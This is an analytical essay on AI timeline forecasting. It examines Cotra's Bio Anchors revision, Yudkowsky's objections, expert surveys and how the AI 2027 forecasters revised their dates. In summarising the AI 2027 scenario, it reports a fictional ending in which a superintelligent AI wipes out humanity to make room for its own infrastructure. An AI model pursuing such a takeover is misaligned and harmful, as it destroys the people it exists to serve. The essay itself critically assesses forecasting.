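She listed her reasons roughly in order of importance. The first was that AI would need to do less than she had assumed in 2020, when she pictured a system that could do almost anything a remote worker can, especially scientific research. She now thought automating most AI research would be enough, because those systems would soon help build the remaining capabilities. If AI speeds researchers up tenfold, work that would have taken them ten years takes one.

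A system that only has to do AI research may not need to learn unfamiliar skills as efficiently as people do. Cotra had expected that ability to require training on very long tasks. If it was unnecessary, the short-horizon anchor, which requires less computation, became more plausible. She also gave more weight to scaling up language models to roughly the size of a brain. Her old model had extended past trends in research, but she now expected investment and AI tools to speed them up. Progress in deep learning had not stalled, and models had beaten forecasters' expectations on some benchmarks. She also corrected a mistake in her estimate of the price of computation in 2020, which had been nearly ten times cheaper than she had assumed.

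One observation, made before ChatGPT came out that November, pushed her the other way. She was surprised that companies had not made more commercial use of language models, and took this as a sign that the models were less impressive than she had thought.

The first reason deserves some suspicion because it rests on a new definition, which Cotra called a "somewhat lower bar". But she announced the change, explained how the weaker system would lead to the stronger one, and had no missed date to hide, since her 2050 median was still 28 years away. The new definition does mean that the 2050 and 2040 medians aren't forecasts of exactly the same thing.

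Cotra described her own motives more frankly than most of Tetlock's experts did. She thought she might still be revising too slowly, because a large change would make her earlier self look unreasonable and holding on to some of the old view might protect her reputation. She also saw pressure to move toward shorter timelines. Most of her friends believed in them, which helped to justify their careers. For two years she had constantly heard that her dates were too late, though most economists and machine-learning researchers would probably have called them too early.

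The revision changed her plans only a little. She expected to be "more forceful and less sheepish" when recruiting people to work on AI safety. The extra urgency follows from the new date, as it would for anyone who learned that a deadline was ten years earlier than they had thought, though someone who has just read *When Prophecy Fails* might see a believer who recruits harder after a forecast goes wrong.

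### What Alexander thinks went wrong

Alexander returned to the model in 2026 in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* on Astral Codex Ten. He credits Cotra with seeing that AI would improve mainly through more computation, and with predicting spending and chip prices fairly well. Her largest error was expecting algorithms to become about 30 percent more efficient each year, when the real figure was about 200 percent. She also did not account for companies running each training job for longer. Altogether, Alexander writes, she expected effective computation (the amount available, adjusted for better algorithms) to grow 3.6-fold a year, and it grew 10.7-fold.

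These numbers come from a report card that John Crox compiled in 2025 using Epoch AI's data. Crox was grading Tom Davidson's 2023 extension of the model, which added the effect of AI speeding up its own development and gave a median of 2043. With Epoch's figures, the extension gives 2030.

The medium-horizon example depends heavily on assumptions about algorithmic progress. If algorithms become three times as efficient every year, without the thousandfold ceiling, the training run costs about $80 billion in 2031. On Cotra's assumptions, it does not become that cheap until shortly before 2050.

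Cotra had relied mainly on one study of algorithms, which found that the computation needed to match AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier, halved every 16 months between 2012 and 2019. She suspected that a narrow benchmark exaggerated progress on harder problems, so she assumed a halving time of two to three and a half years. Later research suggested that the benchmark instead understated progress, because researchers have already found most of the improvements on an easy task and find them faster at the frontier.

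Cotra had warned readers that she had spent less time on algorithms than on any other part of the model. A blogger called Nostalgebraist noticed at the time that this part rested on a single paper about image classifiers, but he mentioned it only in passing while criticizing her assumptions about chips. Marius Hobbhahn, who works on AI safety at Apollo Research, later objected that she had used fixed numbers instead of ranges, which made the model overconfident. This seems to me the most useful criticism, because ranges would have put more probability on early dates even if nobody knew the right numbers.

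A commenter on Astral Codex Ten proposed a less flattering explanation, that social pressure might have fixed the answer in advance. If the figure for algorithms had been right, the commenter suggested, Cotra would have adjusted something else until the date looked respectable. The commenter found it suspicious that her 2022 revision, which she attributed mostly to further thought and conversation, went the same way as opinion around her. Alexander replied that hardly any other research on algorithms existed in 2020, so she had little freedom to choose. The commenter answered that she had shortened her timeline in 2022 without simply raising that figure, so she must have been able to adjust other parts of the model. That is a good answer to Alexander, but it shows only that she could have adjusted the model to reach a respectable date.

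It is also too early to call the headline forecast wrong. Matthew Barnett, in a reply reproduced with Yudkowsky (2025), *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, pointed out that Cotra's definition requires the world economy to grow by 20 to 30 percent a year. His own median date for that growth was around 2045. The growth rates Cotra put into the model have proved wrong, but her forecast date can't be proved wrong for decades unless transformative AI arrives early. Crox's 2030 is also a forecast, and agreeing with current opinion doesn't test it.

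### Yudkowsky's objection

Yudkowsky had attacked the method in December 2021, in an essay whose title called biology-inspired timelines "the trick that never works". He did not believe that the amount of computation in brains or in evolution reveals how much an AI will need. He also expected the calculation to become irrelevant, because if existing methods would pay off only in the 2050s, researchers would probably find better ones first. He later summarized his reply to Cotra as "You don't know, I don't know, your premises are clearly false", and added that if she insisted on hearing which way she was wrong, her timelines were too long.

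He seems to have been right about the direction. His reason has held up less well, since no new approach has yet replaced the old one. Astral Codex Ten defends him by arguing that he had offered two routes to an early date, quick success for deep learning or a new method, and that the first appears to be happening. This is fair, but a forecaster who names two routes and stresses the wrong one deserves less credit than one who picks the right one.

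Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led AI 2027, took the model more seriously. He went through Cotra's spreadsheet, changed the values he disagreed with, and remembers getting a median of about 2030. Yudkowsky asked why, if the same method could produce 2030 or 2050, people didn't admit that their intuitions came before the numbers. Kokotajlo answered that working with the model had changed his intuitions. The method can produce very different dates, but other people were able to find the faulty number in the spreadsheet six years later, which they couldn't have done with an unexplained hunch.

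### What did Open Philanthropy believe?

In December 2025 Yudkowsky asked effective altruists (members of a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with money and careers) to refute a story he had been telling in private about Open Philanthropy, which had funded the model, and the movement's Oxford wing. In his account, both had believed that AGI was 30 or more years away and that the chance of ruin was 10 percent or less, and they had let those beliefs steer grants and promoted them over better ones.

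Yudkowsky's examples were Cotra's median and a report by Joe Carlsmith, also of Open Philanthropy, which put the risk from power-seeking AI at about 5 percent. He recalled staff telling him in person that these views would decide whether his institute got money. He said in advance that he would change his mind if shown evidence that, before ChatGPT, people with shorter timelines and higher estimates of risk had controlled substantial grants, or that Open Philanthropy had put its reputation behind their views. Evidence that the organization tolerated internal dissent would not be enough.

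In 2017 Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher, asked staff at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute to draw their probabilities for AGI without seeing one another's. Their medians were 2024, 2032, 2034 (three people), 2035, 2054 and 2079, so five of the eight were 2034 or earlier. William MacAskill, another Oxford philosopher, remembered a "timelines scare" that year, when a couple of leading safety researchers argued for AGI within about five years. That forecast was too early, and it came from the same circle as Cotra's.

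The evidence about grants is weaker. In the longer argument on LessWrong under *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, one commenter estimated that Open Philanthropy had aimed most of its AI safety spending at scenarios with short timelines and high risk, because staff thought they could do more good in those. Another, who had worked on Davidson's model, said that its main argument existed by December 2021. Muehlhauser, writing as lukeprog, had said in *lukeprog's quick takes* that Open Philanthropy had "no single institutional view". Yudkowsky replied that money from people who think a danger is remote tends to pay for papers that do more harm than good.

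A third commenter described a private talk in 2018 by two people close to Open Philanthropy. They took short timelines seriously but demanded secrecy, fearing that others would hear that AI was important and miss that it was dangerous. If accurate, this account contradicts the claim that everyone around the organization expected a long wait, but it also supports the complaint that the public heard mostly the longer dates.

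On the evidence in these threads, Yudkowsky was wrong about what many of the Oxford people believed but has a reasonable case about what Open Philanthropy promoted. Whether long timelines controlled its grants remains unsettled, because both sides offered recollections. A count of the grants would be better evidence. Owen Cotton-Barratt, another researcher from the Oxford group, thought the two reports were earnest attempts to reason in public. Yudkowsky accepted that they were earnest but said people should aim higher than "earnest error".

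### Forecasters outside the community

People with no stake in AI risk often forecast even slower progress. A commenter in the LessWrong thread recalled that Cotra's report had predicted billion-dollar training runs by 2025. In 2022, a group of superforecasters expected the largest run of 2024 to cost $35 million and the largest of 2050 to cost only $300 million.

AI Impacts, a research group that is part of the AI-risk community, has surveyed people who publish at leading AI conferences, most of whom are outside that community. It asks them about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

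| Survey | Median for high-level machine intelligence | Years away |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 |
| Summer 2022 | 2060 | 38 |
| Autumn 2023 | 2047 | 24 |
| Published September 2026 | 2042 | 16 |

The median barely moved over the six years in which GPT-3 was released, then moved 13 years earlier in little more than a year. Researchers seem to have been slow to revise their forecasts until ChatGPT made progress hard to miss. The numbers are rough, however. In 2023 AI Impacts also asked when machines could fully automate every occupation, and the median was 2116, though this sounds like nearly the same event. Each round also includes different people, so the table can't show whether any individual researcher admitted a mistake.

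In April and May 2026, the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's standing panel predicted that AGI would arrive in 2050, assuming it arrives before 2100. The institute's definition was demanding, requiring AI to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The institute has also said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. Those results come from tests AI systems have already taken, and an expert could underestimate them and still be right about 2050.

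### Cheap admissions

Forecasters whose predictions were too slow have mostly said so plainly. Cotra published her revision within two years. MacAskill wrote that he thought he had been wrong about timelines in 2017. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* reverses an earlier prediction that AI would progress more slowly in 2026 than in 2025, and explains a past mistake. Yudkowsky, by contrast, seems never to have specifically retracted his guess about nanotechnology by 2010.

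For people who work on AI safety, learning that AI is coming sooner makes their work look more important. Cotra noticed this in her own case, writing that her choices since 2020 looked "even better on my new views than my old." Admitting that AI is further off than expected would be harder for them, since it weakens their case for urgency. The candor of a few forecasters whose dates were too late is therefore weak evidence of how the community will behave if its current dates prove too early.

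Faster progress is also weaker evidence of danger than people sometimes assume. Yudkowsky accuses Open Philanthropy of bad timelines and bad estimates of ruin, and events since 2020 bear mainly on the timelines. Carlsmith's report allows a rough check. He estimated a 5 percent risk of ruin by multiplying several probabilities, beginning with a 65 percent chance that building the kind of AI he was worried about would become possible and affordable by 2070. If recent progress raises that chance to 100 percent and changes nothing else, his estimate rises to about 8 percent.

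Speed can raise the other factors too, since researchers will have had less time to make the systems safe. But AI has improved mostly through steady, measurable growth in computation, as Cotra assumed, which counts against the theory that a few insights will produce a sudden leap. This progress brings AGI closer, but it also gives anyone whose fear depended on the leap a reason to think AGI somewhat less dangerous.

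Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complain in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that the safety community has no standard argument for critics to answer. They have a stake in the dispute because they work at Mechanize, a company that its critics say will help destroy the world. Their complaint has some force against anyone who treats each new model as proof of danger. A forecaster who became more afraid because AI sped up should say how much of the added fear comes from having less time for safety research, and what evidence supports the rest.

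## AI 2027 and its changing dates

Daniel Kokotajlo, who got a median of about 2030 by changing the numbers in Cotra's spreadsheet, later founded the AI Futures Project. Its best-known work, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), is a month-by-month scenario, published on 3 April 2025, in which AI systems take over AI research and become superintelligent by the end of 2027. The group has since moved its dates later and then earlier again. Because 2027 has not ended, *AI 2027* is not yet a failed prophecy, but the group has already had to decide several times what to do when events didn't match its forecast.

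### The scenario and its authors

Kokotajlo had been a researcher at OpenAI. In 2021 he wrote a forecast of AI up to 2026. Kokotajlo and colleagues concede that the forecast "got many things wrong", but it anticipated US chip export controls and training runs costing $100 million. His co-author Eli Lifland ranks first on the all-time leaderboard of the RAND Forecasting Initiative. Thomas Larsen had done safety research at Yudkowsky's institute, Romeo Dean was a student at Harvard, and Scott Alexander turned the group's material into a story.

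The story follows a fictional American company called OpenBrain. AI automates much of its coding early in 2026, and the Chinese government merges its country's AI projects in mid-2026. OpenBrain has a superhuman coder by March 2027 and a superintelligence by the end of that year. The story has two endings. In one, as The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* summarizes it, the AI wipes out humanity around 2030 to make room for its own infrastructure. In the other, governments intervene and people survive.

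The group forecasts several milestones, and newspapers have often confused them:

- **Automated coder:** an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.
- **Superhuman coder:** the milestone in the 2025 scenario, similar to the automated coder but somewhat stronger.
- **Superhuman AI researcher:** a company would rather dismiss its human researchers and rely on AI alone than have a team of the world's best researchers without AI.
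- **Top-expert-dominating AI:** an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The group means this when it writes "AGI".
- **Superintelligence:** an AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks.

In the story, these milestones arrive within months of one another, but a forecaster could expect the automated coder in 2028 and still think AGI was many years away.

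Lifland said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the scenario's timing was close to Kokotajlo's median when the group began writing. By publication, Kokotajlo's median had moved past 2027, and Alexander subtitled his launch post, Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated". Lifland's median for the arrival of the superhuman coder was 2030. FutureSearch (2025), a forecasting company that helped write the timeline forecast, expected superhuman coders to take about three times as long to arrive as the other forecasters did.

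In November 2025 the authors added a note to the scenario saying that 2027 had been their modal year, meaning the most likely one, and that their medians were later. Both statements can be true. Suppose a forecaster gives a milestone a 20 percent chance of arriving in 2027, 15 percent in 2028, 12 percent in 2029, 10 percent in 2030 and less in each year after that. Her most likely year is 2027, even though she thinks there is an 80 percent chance that the milestone won't arrive that year, and her median is 2030.

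Writing a scenario one step at a time also tends to make it too fast. If the author always picks the most likely length for the next step, the scenario leaves out the occasional long delay. Early finishes can't make up for these delays, because a step that usually takes six months can run three years late but can finish at most six months early.

### How the forecast works

The group starts from a measurement by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems. METR estimates how long a skilled person would take to do each task in a large set, then tests which ones an AI can complete. An AI's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a chosen success rate, usually 50 or 80 percent. An AI with an 80 percent time horizon of one hour completes about four in five of the tasks that take a skilled person an hour.

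Time horizons have been doubling every few months. The forecasters guess how long the horizon must become before a company could do without its programmers, then work out when AI will get there. The answer depends heavily on whether the doublings themselves speed up. As an invented example, suppose the next doubling takes four months:

| Doublings still needed | If every doubling takes four months | If each is 10 percent shorter than the last |
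|---|---|---|
| 12 | 48 months | 29 months |
| 20 | 80 months | 35 months |
| Infinitely many | Never | 40 months |

The figures in the right-hand column can never exceed 40 months, because they come from the same kind of sum that gave the young Yudkowsky his four years. A forecaster who assumes that each doubling takes less time than the last will therefore get an early date almost regardless of how capable AI is now or how capable it must become.

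This is the most serious technical objection to the method, and the forecasters now largely accept it. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) lists two "huge weaknesses" of relying on time horizons: people disagree strongly about how much the trend accelerates, which can lead to vastly different dates, and it's unclear whether any finite horizon would be enough to replace programmers.

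After the coding milestone, the 2025 forecast depended on how much AI would speed up research. Taylor Lunt (2025), in *My AI Predictions for 2027*, examines one step, from the superhuman coder to the superhuman AI researcher. The forecasters gave a 15 percent chance that this step would need no further work, a 25 percent chance that it would need two years of work at human speed, and a 60 percent chance that it would need five. They summarized this as four years if any work was needed. They then assumed that superhuman coders would make research five times faster, and arrived at 0.3 years. Four years of work at five times the speed would take 0.8 years, so the published figure also seems to rely on the speed-up growing towards the 25-fold they assumed for the next milestone.

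Lunt, a programmer, asks why the chances were 25 and 30 percent and not 0.001 or 99.999, and concludes that the mathematics only combines guesses. He is right that the inputs were guesses. Nobody had data on how fast superhuman coders do research, and the forecasters said they were highly uncertain. But Lunt's own predictions rest on intuition too, as he says, and anyone forecasting something unprecedented has to guess somewhere. His complaint about presentation is harder to answer, because the group linked its story to 193 pages of supporting research, which can make guesses look like measurements.

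Alexander defended the group by saying that "they're actually following their math", and that when they redid the calculation and got different results, they said so. This is accurate but incomplete, because the group also chose the numbers that went into the calculation. The wiki page *AI Futures Project*, which quotes Alexander, also records that the group replied to the blogger titotal's critique of its timeline model.

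### The dates since publication

| When | Milestone | Forecast | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder | March 2027 in the story, December 2028 from the model, 2030 as Lifland's median | Growing time horizons, then AI speeding up research |
| Late 2025 | Unspecified in Kokotajlo's post, which Marcus took to mean AGI | "Around 2030" | Events somewhat slower than the scenario |
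| 31 December 2025 | Automated coder | Kokotajlo late 2029, Lifland early 2032 | A new model, with less help from AI before coding is fully automated |
| 31 December 2025 | Superintelligence | 2034, as the press reported it | The same model |
| 2 April 2026 | Automated coder | Kokotajlo mid-2028, Lifland mid-2030 | Time horizons growing faster than expected, and better coding models |
| 2 April 2026 | AGI, in the top-expert sense | Both medians about a year and a half earlier | The same evidence |
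| 16 August 2026 | Automated coder | Kokotajlo November 2027, Halstead January 2029, Lifland January 2030 | Two new ways of estimating the date, which agreed with the old one |
| 10 November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | All the authors say it will probably arrive in 2027 | METR's investigation of Anthropic |
| 10 November 2026 | AGI, in the top-expert sense | 35 to 65 percent before 2028 | The same investigation |

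Brendan Halstead, who belongs to the group but did not write the original scenario, first published his own forecast in August. The medians also don't show how much the forecasters disagree. That month Kokotajlo gave a 90 percent chance of an automated coder by April 2030, while Lifland gave the same chance by October 2070.

The December 2025 update seems to have moved the model's dates more than the forecasters' own. In *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), the group reported that the new model put full coding automation three to five years later than the old one. Lifland's date moved only about two years, from 2030 to early 2032, because he had never believed the old model's date of December 2028. He had added time to his forecast for mistakes he couldn't identify, and he wrote in 2026 that he was glad he did.

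### Whether the scenario was postponed

Kokotajlo announced the later date in a post on X. He wrote that events were somewhat behind the scenario, and that the group's forecasts, already later than 2027 at publication, were now "a bit longer still". Marcus treated the post as a confession in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*. He wrote that the United States had built its national policy around a fantasy, and that the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan was angry at having been "sold a bill of goods".

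After the December update, eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* (2026) described the forecasters as backpedaling. Both eWeek and The Independent remarked that the new forecast gave no date for the destruction of humanity. But the new model forecasts only AI capabilities, and the original extinction date came from one of the story's two endings. In January 2026 the group published a correction of these accounts, saying that its members had never been confident that AGI would arrive in 2027, according to Longterm Wiki's *Clarifying How Our AI Timelines Forecasts Have Changed Since AI 2027*.

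People often claim after a missed prediction that they never really meant the date, as Martin did about being picked up by a saucer. With AI 2027, readers can check that claim against what the group published beforehand, including Alexander's subtitle from launch day. Kokotajlo has also consistently called the scenario one of many possible futures, according to eWeek. These statements support the group's defence, though someone who read only the title would have missed them.

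It doesn't hold for the title, because a group that names its scenario after a year should expect people to remember the year. The clarifying note appeared more than seven months after publication, when the story had already reached the White House. Lunt compares the scenario to a man who says he is highly uncertain about when he will die but gives the date and time to the second. Tetlock had found that vivid scenarios make even experts overestimate the chance of the events described, so the authors had reason to expect the same effect on their readers.

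Marcus had written in 2025 that there was "probably some very small probability" of the future going exactly as described. Lifland would presumably agree, since he told AXRP that every added detail makes a scenario less likely, and that the group accepted this in order to offer specific hypotheses. The story's improbability is therefore no evidence that it is set in the wrong decade. Marcus also forecast that AGI would not arrive in Donald Trump's second term, which ends in January 2029. He gave no probability, but he worded the forecast as nearly certain.

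Marcus's claim about national policy needs more evidence than he gives. Vice President JD Vance appeared to refer to AI 2027 in a May 2025 interview while discussing an arms race with China, according to Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*. Marcus adds that podcasts popular in the White House promoted the scenario and wouldn't let him rebut it. This shows that powerful people had heard of the scenario, but not which decisions they would have made differently without it. The authors wanted to slow AI down, and the administration didn't adopt that goal.

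In his later essay on the doomers' own goal, Marcus makes a better argument, which doesn't require officials to have believed in doom. He thinks people who proclaimed AGI imminent gave free publicity to the companies building it and helped persuade the government that language models were vital to the nation's survival. If he is right, a scenario written to warn about a race could have sped it up, whatever its authors' median forecasts were.

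### Kokotajlo's changed requirement

In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead gave several reasons for moving their dates earlier again. METR's revised measurements showed a faster trend, and new models had kept up with it. Kokotajlo and Lifland had both assumed that time horizons were doubling every five and a half months, and they shortened this to four and four and a half months respectively.

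Kokotajlo also lowered a threshold that METR does not measure, the 80 percent time horizon he thought an AI would need to count as an automated coder. He cut it from three years to one "due to the impressiveness of Opus 4.6", a model from Anthropic.

Kokotajlo lowered the time horizon he thinks an automated coder would need, but he kept the definition, which concerns whether a company would rather lose its engineers or its AI. The change can look bad, because "impressiveness" is not a measurement and a forecaster who wants an earlier date can always get one by requiring less. But the time horizon is only his guess about what would meet the definition, and it ought to change with evidence. If a model with a horizon of a few hours is more useful to engineers than he expected, a shorter horizon will probably be enough to replace them.

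Lowering the requirement from three years to one removes log₂ 3, or about 1.6, doublings. This brings the date forward by about six months if every doubling takes four months, but by only about two months if doublings accelerate as in the earlier example. Kokotajlo's median moved by about a year and a half, so the new requirement explains a minority of the change. Lifland's median moved at least as far, and the group mentions no such cut for him. Most of the revision therefore came from evidence that both forecasters shared.

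Kokotajlo didn't say beforehand what a model would have to do for him to lower the requirement, or what would make him raise it. So nobody can tell whether a disappointing model with the same time horizon would have moved his guess in the other direction.

In the April update, the forecasters also noted that some researchers at AI companies were "doubling down" on claims that automated research was close, and counted this slightly in favour of early dates. They reasoned that if nobody inside the companies expected full coding automation by 2029, that would be good evidence against it, so the fact that some people there do expect it must be some evidence for it. This reasoning is valid, but the evidence is weak, as the forecasters acknowledged. Believers also double down because they have committed themselves to a belief, and employees may do so because the value of their shares depends on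 it.

By August the group had found a method that depends less on an arbitrary horizon. Coding uplift is the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers, and the group assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's guesses were an uplift of 2 at present, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 when an automated coder arrives:

log₂((20 − 1) ÷ (2 − 1)) × 5 months ≈ 21 months

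Counting from August 2026, that gives May 2028. His overall forecast was earlier, partly because the full model also accounts for AI speeding up its own development.

Estimates of the present uplift differ. A METR study found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, though METR thought this was too low because developers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Anthropic's employees reported about 4. If Kokotajlo's other guesses stay the same, the predicted date is May 2029 with an uplift of 1.2 and September 2027 with an uplift of 4.

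The group also estimated the date from AI companies' revenue. Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave him nearly the same answer, and became slightly more confident. But he had chosen the inputs for all three, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three separate forecasters would be. The AI Futures Project admitted that its members might have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views. They had tried to choose their inputs before looking at the results, but Lifland saw the simple uplift model's output first.

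### How the forecasters graded themselves

In February 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo graded the scenario's predictions for 2025 and put progress at roughly 65 percent of the scenario's pace. In August they raised this to between 70 and 90 percent, depending on which measures they included and how they combined them. Kokotajlo settled on about 75 percent.

They use the score to make new forecasts by stretching the scenario's timeline. A milestone that the scenario places 20 months after publication would take 27 months at 75 percent of the scenario's pace (mid-2027) and 33 months at 60 percent (January 2028). Kokotajlo gave these same approximate dates for the automated coder.

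The score averages very different things. When the group first published it, the blog Second Thoughts pointed out that uplift had reached only 17 percent of the predicted level, while revenue had reached 80 percent. It complained that the 65 percent score came mainly from benchmark results and data-centre construction, which provide little direct evidence of what AI can do in real work. A member of the group replied that revenue had since overtaken the prediction. That is a good point about revenue, but uplift matters more because the whole plot depends on AI speeding up research.

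The forecasters chose the measures, estimated some of the values and decided how to combine them. For the August grading, they dropped some older predictions about benchmarks in mid-2025 and computing power in late 2025, and left out one about a Chinese company's computing budget for lack of data. There may be good reasons for each choice, and the forecasters published a spreadsheet of their estimates. But because the set of predictions changed, the earlier score of 65 percent and the later one of about 75 percent aren't directly comparable.

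They did admit several misses. China had not merged its AI projects, and the leading American companies were less secure against hackers than in the story. Their largest error was about public attention to AI, which they had planned to measure with a particular survey. They suggested that AI did seem much more prominent and that perhaps they should have picked a better measure. They may be right about the measure, but this is close to an excuse, because they picked the survey in advance so that they could judge the forecast by it whatever the result.

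### The investigation inside Anthropic

In November 2026 the group made its largest change in the shortest time. METR had spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. On a score combining many tests, Anthropic's models had improved by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 points a year from then on. *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that METR estimated the new rate at 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Under other assumptions about how hard the tests are, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9.

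METR guessed that about 80 percent of the extra speed came from AI helping with research. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated from this, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, that AI's help alone had raised the pace of progress to about 1.7 times its historical rate (1 + 0.8 × 0.9). That speed-up came five months earlier than in the 2025 scenario. Less than three months before, even the most aggressive version of the model, Kokotajlo's, had given under a 4 percent chance of so large a speed-up by November.

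The group then kept only the model's simulated futures in which AI had produced that speed-up. In these, the median arrival date for a superhuman AI researcher was February 2027. Adding a condition about the pace in May made the median later, and simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. Lifland said his own median had moved from about 2030 to 2027.

Filtering a model this way treats METR's estimate as fact, although the group does write "if they're right". When a good model gives a speed-up a 4 percent chance and METR reports it anyway, either the model or the report may be wrong. Suppose a reader starts from that 4 percent and thinks METR would report such a speed-up 60 percent of the time if it were real and 5 percent of the time if it weren't. After reading the report, she should give it about a 33 percent chance of being real. A reader who trusts METR more, or the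 model less, would go higher.

Outsiders also can't check the most important part. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that Anthropic redacted most of METR's reasons for the 80 percent figure, and that METR acknowledges readers have to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal. The new estimate is also hard to reconcile with the August grading, in which AI's contribution to research was one of the measures furthest behind the scenario. By November the forecasters thought a closely related measure was months ahead. Research at Anthropic can't have changed that much in twelve weeks, so either they had badly underestimated what was already happening or they are now overestimating it.

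In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi says he thinks the group had underestimated AI progress, and that much of its sudden change made up for months of revising too little. He still puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 percent. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) says he wrote an explainer largely confirming METR's findings on how much AI helps with AI research, but then became uneasy about the conclusions people were drawing from them. He argues that it is a separate question whether an AI that excels at such research would soon surpass experts in every other field, and people with long timelines mostly doubt that it would. His objection applies much more to the group's 35 to 65 percent for AGI before 2028 than to its forecast about AI researchers.

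In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam objects to all evidence from tests. He thinks data from inside OpenAI and Google suggest that AI completes much shorter tasks in real work than METR's measure or AI 2027 would imply, and that the gap grew between June and October 2026. He used little data from Anthropic, which had not published comparable detail, so his findings and METR's could both be correct about different companies. But tests favour tasks with clear answers, and the score behind METR's estimate comes mostly from such tests.

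### What the checklist shows

This group records its forecasts beforehand better than anyone else whose dates have come up so far. It publishes definitions, medians and full probability distributions, and lets readers change the assumptions online. But Kokotajlo's "around 2030" had no milestone attached, and the milestone that gets the most attention has changed from the superhuman coder to the automated coder to the superhuman AI researcher. Readers who compare the headlines without reading the definitions will see the date move repeatedly, but part of that movement comes from the change in milestone.

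The forecasters have also admitted misses, mostly in the terms of their original predictions. In November they wrote that their model had been wrong and listed possible reasons, but they reached no firm conclusion about which was correct.

Honest revisions should go in both directions over time, and these did. The group moved its dates later when many people were excited about early ones, then earlier after the press had announced a retreat, which is difficult to explain as the protection of a fixed date. It is harder to say whether the changes were the right size. Kokotajlo's April change rested mostly on measurements. The November change rested on one investigation that outsiders cannot fully check, and that change may prove too large.

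The group asked for more when its forecasts pointed to an earlier arrival, but there is no sign that it asked for less when its dates moved later at the end of 2025. In November, after deciding that an AI researcher would probably arrive within about a year, it called for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. Eight days later it published a plan for slowing development by reallocating computing power. When the dates moved later, Kokotajlo argued that the delay gave people time to act, according to eWeek. That argument is reasonable if the danger is real at any date.

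The current forecast includes a condition that could later be used to excuse a miss. In August the group clarified that its dates assume development goes as fast as is technically feasible, after admitting that its members had been assuming different things. The November forecast likewise assumes "no substantial deliberate slowdown". Stating this in advance is sensible, particularly for people who are campaigning for a slowdown. But if 2027 ends without a superhuman AI researcher, someone will be able to point to a delayed model or a paused training run and say that the condition wasn't met, which is the first of Tetlock's defences. The forecasters could prevent that argument by saying now how large a slowdown would have to be to count.

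## Reactions to GPT-5 and to the events of 2026

The AI Futures Project moved its dates later in 2025 and earlier in 2026, and many other people in the AI-risk community did the same. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, was disappointing, and for a few months progress seemed to be stalling. By summer 2026, the best systems could often finish programming jobs that take a professional a full day. Nobody's doomsday date passed during this period, so this was not a failed prophecy in the sense of *When Prophecy Fails* (1956). But worriers and sceptics each got an unwelcome surprise within about a year, and both had published enough beforehand for readers to check how they responded.

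### Why GPT-5 disappointed people

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, posted a picture of the Death Star before the launch and then compared using GPT-5 to talking to an expert with a PhD in any subject. *GPT-5 failed the hype test* reports that users soon found it drew maps of the United States with states called "New Jefst" and "Krizona". OpenAI had also shut off its older models without warning. Newport's *What if AI Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?* reports that more than 4,000 people signed a petition within days to bring one of them back, and OpenAI did so. Marcus's *GPT-5* reports that bettors on Polymarket cut the chance that OpenAI would have the best model at the end of August from 75 percent to 14 percent in an hour.

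The name GPT-5 made the reaction worse, because people remembered GPT-4 as a huge advance on GPT-3 and expected another. Marcus judged GPT-5 barely better than a rival's model from the month before. *GPT-5*, a publication from the University of Edinburgh, asked whether AI had "just plateaued".

The measurements were less dramatic. METR estimated that GPT-5 had a 50 percent time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes on software tasks. The forum user tdko, in *tdko's Shortform*, set this beside METR's figure of 1 hour 32 minutes for o3, the model OpenAI had released 113 days earlier:

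log₂(137 ÷ 92) ≈ 0.57 doublings in 113 days, or one doubling every 197 days

The long-run average was about 210 days, so GPT-5 was roughly where the old trend would have put it. METR's *June August 2025 progress report* (2025) even suggested that AI had recently been improving faster than the long-term trend. METR's estimate for OpenAI's next coding model was 2 hours 42 minutes, again on trend. That estimate had a range of 75 to 350 minutes, so one model's score could hardly have shown that progress had stalled or sharply accelerated.

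People had compared GPT-5 with Altman's promises, and it fell far short of them. The shortfall justified complaints about Altman but was weak evidence about the pace of AI. GPT-5's scores did count against forecasts of a sudden acceleration, and readers of the community's own forum used them against AI 2027, the community's best-known scenario. One commenter, replying to tdko, pointed out that GPT-5's 80 percent horizon was 25 minutes, while the fast version of AI 2027's model needed four hours by the end of the year.

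### What the worriers told interviewers

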